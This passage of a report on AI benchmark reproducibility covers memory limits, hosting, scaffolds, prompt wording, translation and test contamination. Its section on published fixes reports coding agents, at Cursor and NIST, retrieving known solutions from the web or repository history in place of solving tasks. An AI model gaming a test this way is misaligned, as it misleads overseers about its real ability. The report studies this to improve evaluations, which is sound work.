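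The cause was how each system enforced memory limits. Container software lets users separately set the memory it reserves for a task and the limit at which it kills the task. Anthropic's engineers had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run, whereas the leaderboard's provider tolerates short spikes. The engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, and kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same. The table gives three of the six.

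| Resource limit | Tasks lost to crashes | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented almost two thirds of the crashes without clearly changing the score, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit prevented crashes in only another 1.6% of runs, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, they would account for less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

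Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mostly removed a fault in the test setup. Beyond that, it changed what the test measured. One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need little memory. A tight limit favors the second group even if both groups understand Bayesian networks equally well. This is differential item functioning caused by a hardware setting. The ability to program with little memory is a legitimate thing to test, but a score that mixes it with other abilities is hard to interpret unless the evaluator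 states the limit.

The p-value of 0.40 is weak evidence that the first step only removed noise. If it comes from an ordinary two-sided test, a difference of about 2 points implies a standard error of roughly 2.3 points and a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +6. The true effect could therefore be zero, or as large as the effect of removing the cap. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved memory and the kill limit separately, and set them so that the scores at the two values fall within noise of each other. With few runs, almost any pair of values would pass that check. An equivalence test with a fixed margin would make it much stricter.

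Tasks that need less memory show a smaller effect. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, scores rose steadily as the engineers added memory, but by only 1.54 points at five times the baseline. Other Anthropic models showed a Terminal-Bench effect in the same direction, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. This gap is important because the memory limit distorts a ranking across developers only if their models respond differently to it.

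Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are known to match. Its engineers have also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they have not measured this. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators usually have to share servers with other users.

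### Hosts and interfaces

For open-weight models, the choice of host can affect scores more than the evaluator's own computers do. Epoch AI compared hosts for five such models on GPQA-Diamond, with four runs per host. With this design, if a model scores about 75%, two equally good hosts will rarely differ by more than about 4 points by chance, so larger gaps need another explanation. The main faults were refused requests, truncated answers and lost settings, rather than differences in how processors round numbers.

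Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the host fails to return 5% of its answers, at random. An evaluator who marks the missing answers wrong gets a score of 76%. One who leaves them out gets 80%, but only because the failures are random. A host that cuts off long answers will probably lose more answers to hard questions, since models tend to write more about those. Leaving out the missing answers then makes the model look better than it is. Reporting the number of missing answers next to the score lets a reader see how much they could change it.

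The model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond answers, so Epoch AI had to drop hosts with lower token limits. In rare cases, a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the limit. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI sees this pattern with other releases, because hosts fix bugs over time. Early scores for a new open model may therefore be too low, at the time when interest in them is greatest, and a rerun months later can show an improvement even though the weights haven't changed.

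A score can also depend on the programming interface, the set of commands through which software sends requests to a model. Most hosts accept requests in a format called Chat Completions, which makes it easy to test many models with one program. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses interface improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. Both figures come from the developers themselves. A likely reason for the differences is that Chat Completions can discard a model's earlier reasoning between steps. Using the same format for every model handicaps those that depend on a feature it lacks.

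Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference for other hosts. But that service sometimes offers weaker data security guarantees, which matters when the test questions are secret. A practical compromise is to run a public test on both services and, if the scores agree, run the private test only on the host the evaluator trusts.

### A common scaffold or the best one

Scaffolds cause some of the largest differences in scores. Switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more than the gap between most neighbors on a leaderboard. Epoch AI finds the effect strongest in weaker models, so it may be smaller for the models of late 2026.

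An evaluator can run every model in the same scaffold or run each model in the scaffold where it does best. Epoch AI considers a simple common scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current systems can do. The choice can change which model scores higher, as these invented scores for two models show.

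| Model | Common scaffold | P's own scaffold | Q's own scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 72% | 61% | 64.3% |
| Q | 63% | 62% | 68% | 64.3% |

Model Q leads by 3 points when both models use the common scaffold, model P leads by 4 when each uses its own, and the averages are equal. More runs would not settle which model is better, because the lead could change with the scaffold even if every score were exact.

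Testing every model with the same scaffold can still favor one of them, because the scaffold's tools and prompts may resemble those that model's developer used in training. Q's 3-point lead may reflect only this resemblance. Giving each model its best scaffold avoids this problem, but the score then depends on how long someone searched for that scaffold, and searching on the test items inflates the score. Commercial scaffolds also change often, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat the test a few months later.

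A buyer needs the score for the model and scaffold that are sold together. A safety team is better off with the best available scaffold, tuned on a separate set of tasks, because underestimating a dangerous ability is a worse mistake than overestimating it. Only claims about the models themselves require scores from several scaffolds. The change in a model's lead from one scaffold to another then shows how much of that lead depends on the pairing of model and scaffold.

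### Access to published fixes

Scaffolds and containers also determine what an agent can look up. The bugs in SWE-bench and its relatives have public fixes, so an agent with internet access can search for them. Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own coding model, Composer, measured how often this happens. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor that did not know which attempts had passed read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts, and in the project's recorded history, which the container included, in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

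Cursor then built a stricter setup that deleted the project's history before the agent started, restored it only for grading, and blocked all network traffic except downloads from approved package registries.

| System | Test | Standard setup | Strict setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
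| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by nearly three points in the standard setup but trailed it by more than four in the strict one. Composer fell from ninth place to last among the 18 configurations that Jain lists for that test. So the standard setup's ranking partly reflects how readily each model searches for answers.

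Cursor has commercial interests here, since it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI and the post recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result that a biased experimenter would be unlikely to produce. Evaluators at NIST also provide some independent support. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, they found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with a solution from the internet, and one such case for o3. They also found agents looking up code on SWE-bench Verified.

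The drop reflects more than cheating, because blocking the web also removes documentation that programmers normally consult, which makes the tasks harder even for an agent that does not cheat. A model that retrieved a published fix may also still have been able to work one out itself. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but it lost only 14.1 points in the strict setup. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could solve about three quarters of them without the published answer.

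The size of the gap depends on details of the setup. Agents tried to find the fixes more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of SWE-bench's containers from before the maintainers removed later history from them. In one task, the container held a version of the program newer than the bug, so when the agent could not reproduce the bug, it concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

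### A new model behind an old name

A host can also change the model itself without changing its name. It may install an update, compress the weights to save memory (quantization) or send some requests to a cheaper model. An evaluator who gets 70% in March and 66% in September then believes the second test repeated the first, though it measured a different system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the case of a dishonest provider that bills for one model and runs another, and notes that this could invalidate the findings of a researcher who relied on the advertised model.

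Such deviations are common, at least among hosts of open models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the tested services for Llama, Meta's family of open models, deviated from the reference weights. Compression or a software bug can cause a deviation, as can fraud.

Evaluators can guard against ordinary updates by requesting a dated version of the model, where the host offers one. To check which model a host is running, they compare distributions of answers rather than exact wording, because rounding alone can change an answer. Asking the model for its name proves little, since a host can instruct any model to give any name.

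For open models, an auditor can run a reference copy on their own computers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor sends a prompt to the host once and to the reference copy many times, scores every answer numerically, and notes where the host's answer ranks among the reference copy's answers. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. A surplus of high or low ranks is evidence of a different model. The method needs no special prompts, which a dishonest host could recognize as an audit and answer with the genuine model while using a different one for other requests.

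A host may also replace only some of the answers. If it sends 10% of requests to a model that scores 60% instead of 80%, the overall score falls to 78%, a drop that normal variation between reruns of a small test could easily hide. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for such partial substitution using only the returned text, so it works even with hosts that reveal no probabilities. It also addresses false accusations, which can arise when an honest host runs the right model with settings that differ from the auditor's single reference setup. Legitimate choices still matter to an evaluator, because compression that lowers a score by two points does so whether or not the host disclosed it.

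Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a proprietary model, but an evaluator can save samples on the first test date and compare them with later ones. *One Token Is Enough* suggests a cheap way to do this. Language models are bad at choosing at random, so when asked for a random number, different models favor different numbers. Each answer takes only one token. If a model answers "7" to such a question 40% of the time and its successor does so 30% of the time, about 350 requests on each date would detect the change with 80% power. If the host sent only a tenth of its requests to the successor, the difference would shrink to one percentage point, and the same test would need about 37,000 requests on each date. Using many different questions reduces these numbers. Item response models offer another check, since a changed model tends to pass an unexpected mix of items.

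Hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a record of the software it has loaded, would be firmer evidence, but it works only if the host cooperates. Without attestation, an evaluator who finds a change should stop using the old score as a baseline and retest all the systems within a short period.

### The same test in several laboratories

Metrologists check reproducibility by having several laboratories measure the same object. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a similar exercise in which the government AI institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024. The institutes documented their choices of settings and prompts, and met weekly.

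| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K's mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their results differed by more than 5 points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, and the standard deviation across the institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

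Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, and their scores differed by 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,319 problems. The United Kingdom got about 21 fewer problems right than the United States. The institutes reported margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 for those two scores, which match the standard errors for a random draw of problems. But all the institutes used the same problems, so these margins are too wide for comparing laboratories, and the gap probably reflects a real difference in procedure, perhaps in the examples.

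SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Its score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this test. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. The gap came from different decisions about how much help to give the model, so debugging could not close it. Because the American prompt differed in both reasoning and instructions, the result does not show which of them mattered.

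The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes its second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, the teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two security benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They started from a shared baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and each institute then varied different settings.

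Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no more successes. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's, so using the same temperature for both would have favored one of them. The agents also ran into bugs in their simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. All three institutes could have reproduced a score lowered by these bugs exactly.

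Dividing the settings among the institutes saved work, but the design depends on close agreement between their baselines. If one institute varied the temperature and another the prompts, a hidden difference between their computers would look like an effect of temperature or prompts. The institutes list the small number of models, limited statistical power and lack of time as limitations.

Few of the network's ten members ran the models in its three published exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded each member's role. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while others translated, annotated or designed tasks. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. Contributing tasks makes a test broader but doesn't show whether another laboratory would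 get the same score.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's draft guidance, *NIST AI 800-2*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST published the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through them in detail. Under the draft, evaluators should design the procedure so that models are comparable, document its settings, test how sensitive the results are to the prompt, and track results over time. They should also limit their claims to what the test supports and consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

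The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft treats repeated runs as optional, to be weighed against cost. They want repeated runs to be required, and they want evaluators to vary the conditions deliberately, for example by simulating errors and timeouts at the host. In their own tests of 14 models, agents often handled such failures well but had trouble with small changes in the wording of a request.

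In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. The network recommends always keeping the grading criteria, scoring guides and graders the same. How far to standardize prompts and model settings depends on the purpose. Evaluators should hold them constant to compare models under equal conditions, but adapt them to the model and record every change to find out what it can do. Choosing between a common scaffold and the best one involves the same decision.

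Evaluators who adapt the settings should do so on items that are not used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score. This prevents tuning from inflating the score but makes the score less precise. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, only 100 to 150 would remain for the final score. For the agent that scored 34.4% in the earlier SWE-bench example, the standard error for similar tasks with a single run would rise from 2.1 points to between 3.9 and 4.7.

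Evaluators should record details such as the model version, the host and any known details of how it runs the model, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards and the exact version of the test code. These records cover most of the differences that the experiments above revealed. Evaluators should also keep complete logs, run each item several times and report the uncertainty. In separate advice on cheating, NIST suggests that evaluators who cannot publish transcripts at least describe the configurations and how they checked the transcripts.

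The network advises evaluators to catch faulty hosts by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This would have caught most of the faults that Epoch AI found. But an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores disagree will miss errors that bring the scores closer together, which biases independent results toward the developer's. Checking the transcripts just as carefully when the scores agree would reduce this bias.

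The network's guide does not cover tests of agents, although memory limits, scaffolds and internet access matter most in those tests. It refers evaluators to the NIST draft and to work by other groups for guidance on testing agents.

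## Does a score hold with new wording, other languages and fresh questions?

An evaluator who has fixed the computer, the host and the scaffold still has to choose the test's wording, language and questions. They can label the options A to D or 1 to 4, ask the question in English or Swahili, or replace it with a new one of the same kind. Each of these changes can shift the score and can also change what the test measures.

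### Prompt format in 2023

In 2023, small changes to a prompt's format could greatly change a language model's score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested six language models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied only the format of the prompt, such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label like "Passage" and the text after it. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two formats.

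That figure is the most extreme of many comparisons. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten formats scores on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the worst, so the typical standard deviation between formats was about 2.4 points.

The effect of format also varied between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a later study by Mizrahi and others of 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing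 the instructions changed both scores and rankings.

### Why 198 questions cannot settle the matter

Models that reason before answering seem less sensitive to prompt wording. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not significant, but a test of 198 questions would detect only large effects.

Suppose two runs of the same setup disagree on a fifth of the questions, or about 40. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of √40/198, or 3.2 points. Among four such runs, the gap between best and worst would average 4.6 points, and it would be 6 points or more in about a quarter of experiments. Epoch AI's range is therefore consistent with prompts making no difference. It is equally consistent with a real difference, because the 95% interval for a single observed gap of 6 points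 would run from about 0 to 12.

More runs would help, but only to support a claim about these particular questions. Under the same assumption, running each of two equally good prompts 22 times would give an 80% chance of showing that their scores differ by less than 2 points.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows how a small test can mislead. The study gave eight reasoning models questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a simple request for the answer, an instruction to act as an expert instructor and work through set steps, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The table gives accuracy for two of the models on the 77 questions of a recent test and on 1,037 older questions.

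| Model | Questions | Plain prompt | Expert prompt | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 77 | 53.2% | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 1,037 | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1,037 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

On the short version of the test, the small model's scores differed by 17 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). On the long version, the difference was not significant (p = 0.62). Ku also tested the long version for equivalence, with a 2-point margin. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons. The two small models passed none. Their averages barely changed, but their results were too variable to rule out a 2-point difference.

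However, GPT-5 had an easier test to pass. It answered only 1.2% of the questions wrong, so its error rate would have to nearly triple to exceed the margin. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how wording affects its answers to questions that are hard for it.

### PrismEval: prompts as groups

Prompts differ in many ways at once, so comparing two of them doesn't show which feature mattered. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset that separates the features. It takes 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varies the symbols that label the options (6 versions), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), the phrasing of the instructions (13) and whether worked examples are included (2). All combinations together give 6,552 versions of each question.

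The accuracy of the model OLMo on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. The order of the answer options may explain much of this range. One order always put the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with one that usually put the correct answer elsewhere. Phrasing had a smaller effect, changing the accuracy of another model, Mistral, by up to 8 percentage points when averaged over all other prompt features.

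A 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, analyzes DOVE with a method called PrismEval. It treats each prompt configuration as a group, much as psychometricians treat the countries that take part in an international school test. Most methods for finding differential item functioning (DIF) compare a few groups, whereas DOVE has thousands. A prompt can also change both the difficulty of the tasks and the capability of the model, which a person's nationality or sex does not do. In simplified form, the idea is

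log-odds of passing = ability − difficulty + prompt effects + item shift

Each prompt effect is a single number for one feature, such as the separator or the phrasing, and it applies to every task. The item shift is whatever remains for one task under one configuration.

The crossed design makes it possible to tell these apart. The full DOVE design combines each separator with every version of the other features, giving 936 configurations per separator, so averaging over them isolates the separator's own effect. Suppose a separator lowers the log-odds of passing by 0.4 on nearly all tasks but by 1.6 on one. A model that would otherwise have an even chance of passing each task would then pass most of them 40% of the time and that one 17% of the time. PrismEval would assign a drop of about 0.4 to the separator and the other 1.2 to that task.

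Averaging over several prompts reduces the influence of any one prompt effect, while a large item shift is a reason to check the task for ambiguity. Because a prompt effect is common to all items, the method can't determine whether it comes from harder tasks or a less capable model.

The thesis applied PrismEval to five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were systematically more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks had large difficulty shifts of their own, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. In simulations, PrismEval recovered the true values accurately when it had enough configurations. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore lower one model's score more than another's. But the models in DOVE have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models that reason before answering may be much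 less sensitive to the prompt.

Testing a model on thousands of prompts is too expensive for most evaluators. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of scores over more than 100 prompt templates from a limited number of answers. An evaluator can then report the median and the weakest tenth of scores instead of the score from one arbitrarily chosen template.

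### Do items keep their difficulty in translation?

Translation changes nearly every word of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* examined two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 mathematics problems in 11 languages) and part of Global MMLU (400 exam questions in seven languages). About 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered each test. The researchers fitted item response models separately for each language and compared the item parameters across languages.

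The order of item difficulty partly held across languages. The average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on Global MMLU, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On MGSM, it was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination, or how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10.

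With so few models, estimates of discrimination are noisy, and noise alone could produce a low correlation. To check this on MGSM, the researchers split the models into random halves and estimated discrimination in the same language from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61. The standard correction for sample size raises this to about 0.76 for the full set of models, so noise explains little of the fall to 0.10. An evaluator who shortens a test by keeping the items that discriminate best in English may therefore keep items that discriminate poorly in Swahili.

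The researchers also tested single items for DIF relative to English, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least. On average across languages, 48% of the tested items on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU showed significant DIF. If a model had an even chance of answering one of these items correctly in one language, its chance in the other differed by about 38 percentage points. Global MMLU's average shift was larger, at 1.50 on the log-odds scale against 1.14 for MGSM, so its lower share of items with significant DIF does not make it the more invariant test. Its estimates are probably less precise.

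Within Global MMLU, the study found DIF in 45% of science and technology items, the highest share of any subject area, and in 24% of humanities items, the lowest. It nevertheless concludes that science and technology questions survive translation best, because their order of difficulty was more consistent. Both results are possible because items can keep their order while the differences in difficulty between them change a lot.

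As with PrismEval, a change that affects all items equally remains ambiguous. Lower scores in Swahili may mean that the model is worse at mathematics in that language or that the translation made every problem harder to understand.

Model rankings were much more stable across languages than individual items were. When the researchers used results in one language to choose half of the items, the shortened test ranked the models much as the full test did in another language. For models whose results were not used to choose the items, the median rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. The models probably differ so much in ability that shifts in single items rarely change their order.

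### A noise floor for language gaps

Rewording a test changes its score even within one language, so a gap between two languages means little until an evaluator knows how large that change is. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) calls this change the noise floor and measures it for ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The test covers social stereotypes rather than capability, but the design would suit any translated test. Each of 362 English items has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and the score measures which one the model assigns the higher probability, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Kumar used machine translation to put the items into seven languages, and measured the noise floor by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English.

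A gap reported without its sign is above zero even when nothing real has changed. If the changes in single items have a standard deviation σ and an average of zero, the expected size of the gap over n items is

σ × √(2/(πn))

With σ = 0.20 and 360 items, this is 0.008, about the same as the typical gap that rewording produced.

The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language. The drop in Spanish was 0.007, no more than rewording produced. The drops in French, Chinese and Arabic were 0.017 to 0.020, just beyond the noise, and those in Korean, Swahili and Hindi were 0.026 to 0.030, clearly beyond it. For a single model, the test would detect a true shift of 0.02 only 19% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 850 items per language, more than twice as many as Kumar had.

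Scores on single items changed far more than the averages. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Among translations that an AI judge rated as fully faithful, the correlation was still only 0.27. Kumar therefore warns against reading a lower average as less bias, because the models may have different preferences in Hindi rather than weaker ones. On a capability test, a model could likewise have equal averages in English and Hindi but very different results on single questions.

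### Rebuilt test sets

An evaluator can also write new questions by the same procedure as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for about ten years. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

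Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes. Developers may have tuned their models to the old images, the new images may be systematically harder, or the new sample may be unlucky. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, bad luck could explain only about one point. Tuning would have given later models higher scores on the old images without much gain on the new ones. Instead, a straight line described the results well:

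CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the original images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate images, scores almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though they had carefully followed the original procedure.

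Item response theory offers another way to look at these results. The last column of the table converts some of their scores to log-odds.

| Test and model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
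| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.53 |

The weakest CIFAR-10 model lost four times as many percentage points as the strongest. The drops are fairly similar within each test when measured in log-odds, which is roughly what a uniformly harder test would produce. The strongest models lost slightly more on this scale, so the finding that better models are more robust depends on measuring the drops in percentage points. The argument against tuning as the explanation holds on either scale, because models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

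Rankings hardly changed overall, except at the top. The ImageNet model that ranked first on the old images ranked third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth moved up to first. These two models had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images.

### What exposure does to a score

Language models train on much of the public internet, which may include the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines how this affected the best-known programming benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests require a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different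 function name fails.

A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the name that the tests require. Its chance of passing then depends on exposure to the fix as well as programming ability, which is differential item functioning (DIF) with models grouped by exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the software version that introduced it.

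Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the leading score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. About 82 tasks in the audit were faulty. If a model without prior exposure to them could pass none, it could score at most about 84%, so a higher score would be evidence of memory or lucky guesses.

To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the published fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, although recall under questioning does not prove that a model used its memory during the test. OpenAI stopped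 reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the advice after it ran a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The leading score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Among the suspect tasks, AI agents under human supervision found 200 that were broken, and engineers found 249.

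By these figures, the leading model passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second, so at least 56 passes by the first count, or 105 by the second, came from broken tasks. Only about 30 of the broken tasks by the first count, and 69 by the second, have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The other passes must have come from tasks with different faults, such as tests that demand unstated details. A model could pass these by a lucky guess, from memory, or by looking up the published fix, as agents did in Cursor's experiment on the same benchmark. OpenAI had found less exposure on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

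A model is less likely to have seen new tasks in training, but a lower score on them does not prove that it had memorized the old ones. The ImageNet scores fell by more than ten points because the new images were harder. An evaluator can separate the two causes with a reference model whose training ended before the old test appeared. If the reference model's score falls by 4 points on the new tasks and the studied model's by 12, greater difficulty probably explains about 4 points and exposure to the old tasks may explain the rest. The comparison works best between models with similar scores, since a harder test lowers high and low scores by different amounts. If every available model has seen the old tasks, as OpenAI's results suggest for SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator has no reference model.

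### When a stable ranking is enough

*AlienBench* (2026), which tests how original a model's descriptions of alien life are, compares six wordings of its prompt using two measures. The rank correlation shows how similarly the models rank under two wordings, and the mean absolute difference is the average size of the change in a model's score between them. If every model loses 8 points under a new wording, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the mean absolute difference is 8.

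A buyer who wants the best of several models needs only their ranking, and can accept that loss of 8 points. A safety team that adds safeguards when a model passes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks can't accept it, because a model at 54% would drop to 46% and not get the safeguards. Anyone who tracks progress over the years also needs stable scores. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop in ImageNet scores on new images was equivalent to about five years of progress.

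Even for a buyer, a high rank correlation may not be enough. Suppose that in a list of 20 models the first falls to third place and the second and third each move up one. The rank correlation is still 0.995 because the other 17 models kept their places, but a buyer choosing among the top three would never consider most of those. It is more useful to check whether the leading models stay in the same order across wordings and fresh questions, and whether the gaps between them are larger than the noise.

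A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers may rank first under every paraphrase and in every translation, because it needs to recognize only enough of the question to recall the answer. This consistency would make its lead look more trustworthy than it is, and only questions the model has never seen could reveal the error.

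## Does a test measure the same ability in different AI models?

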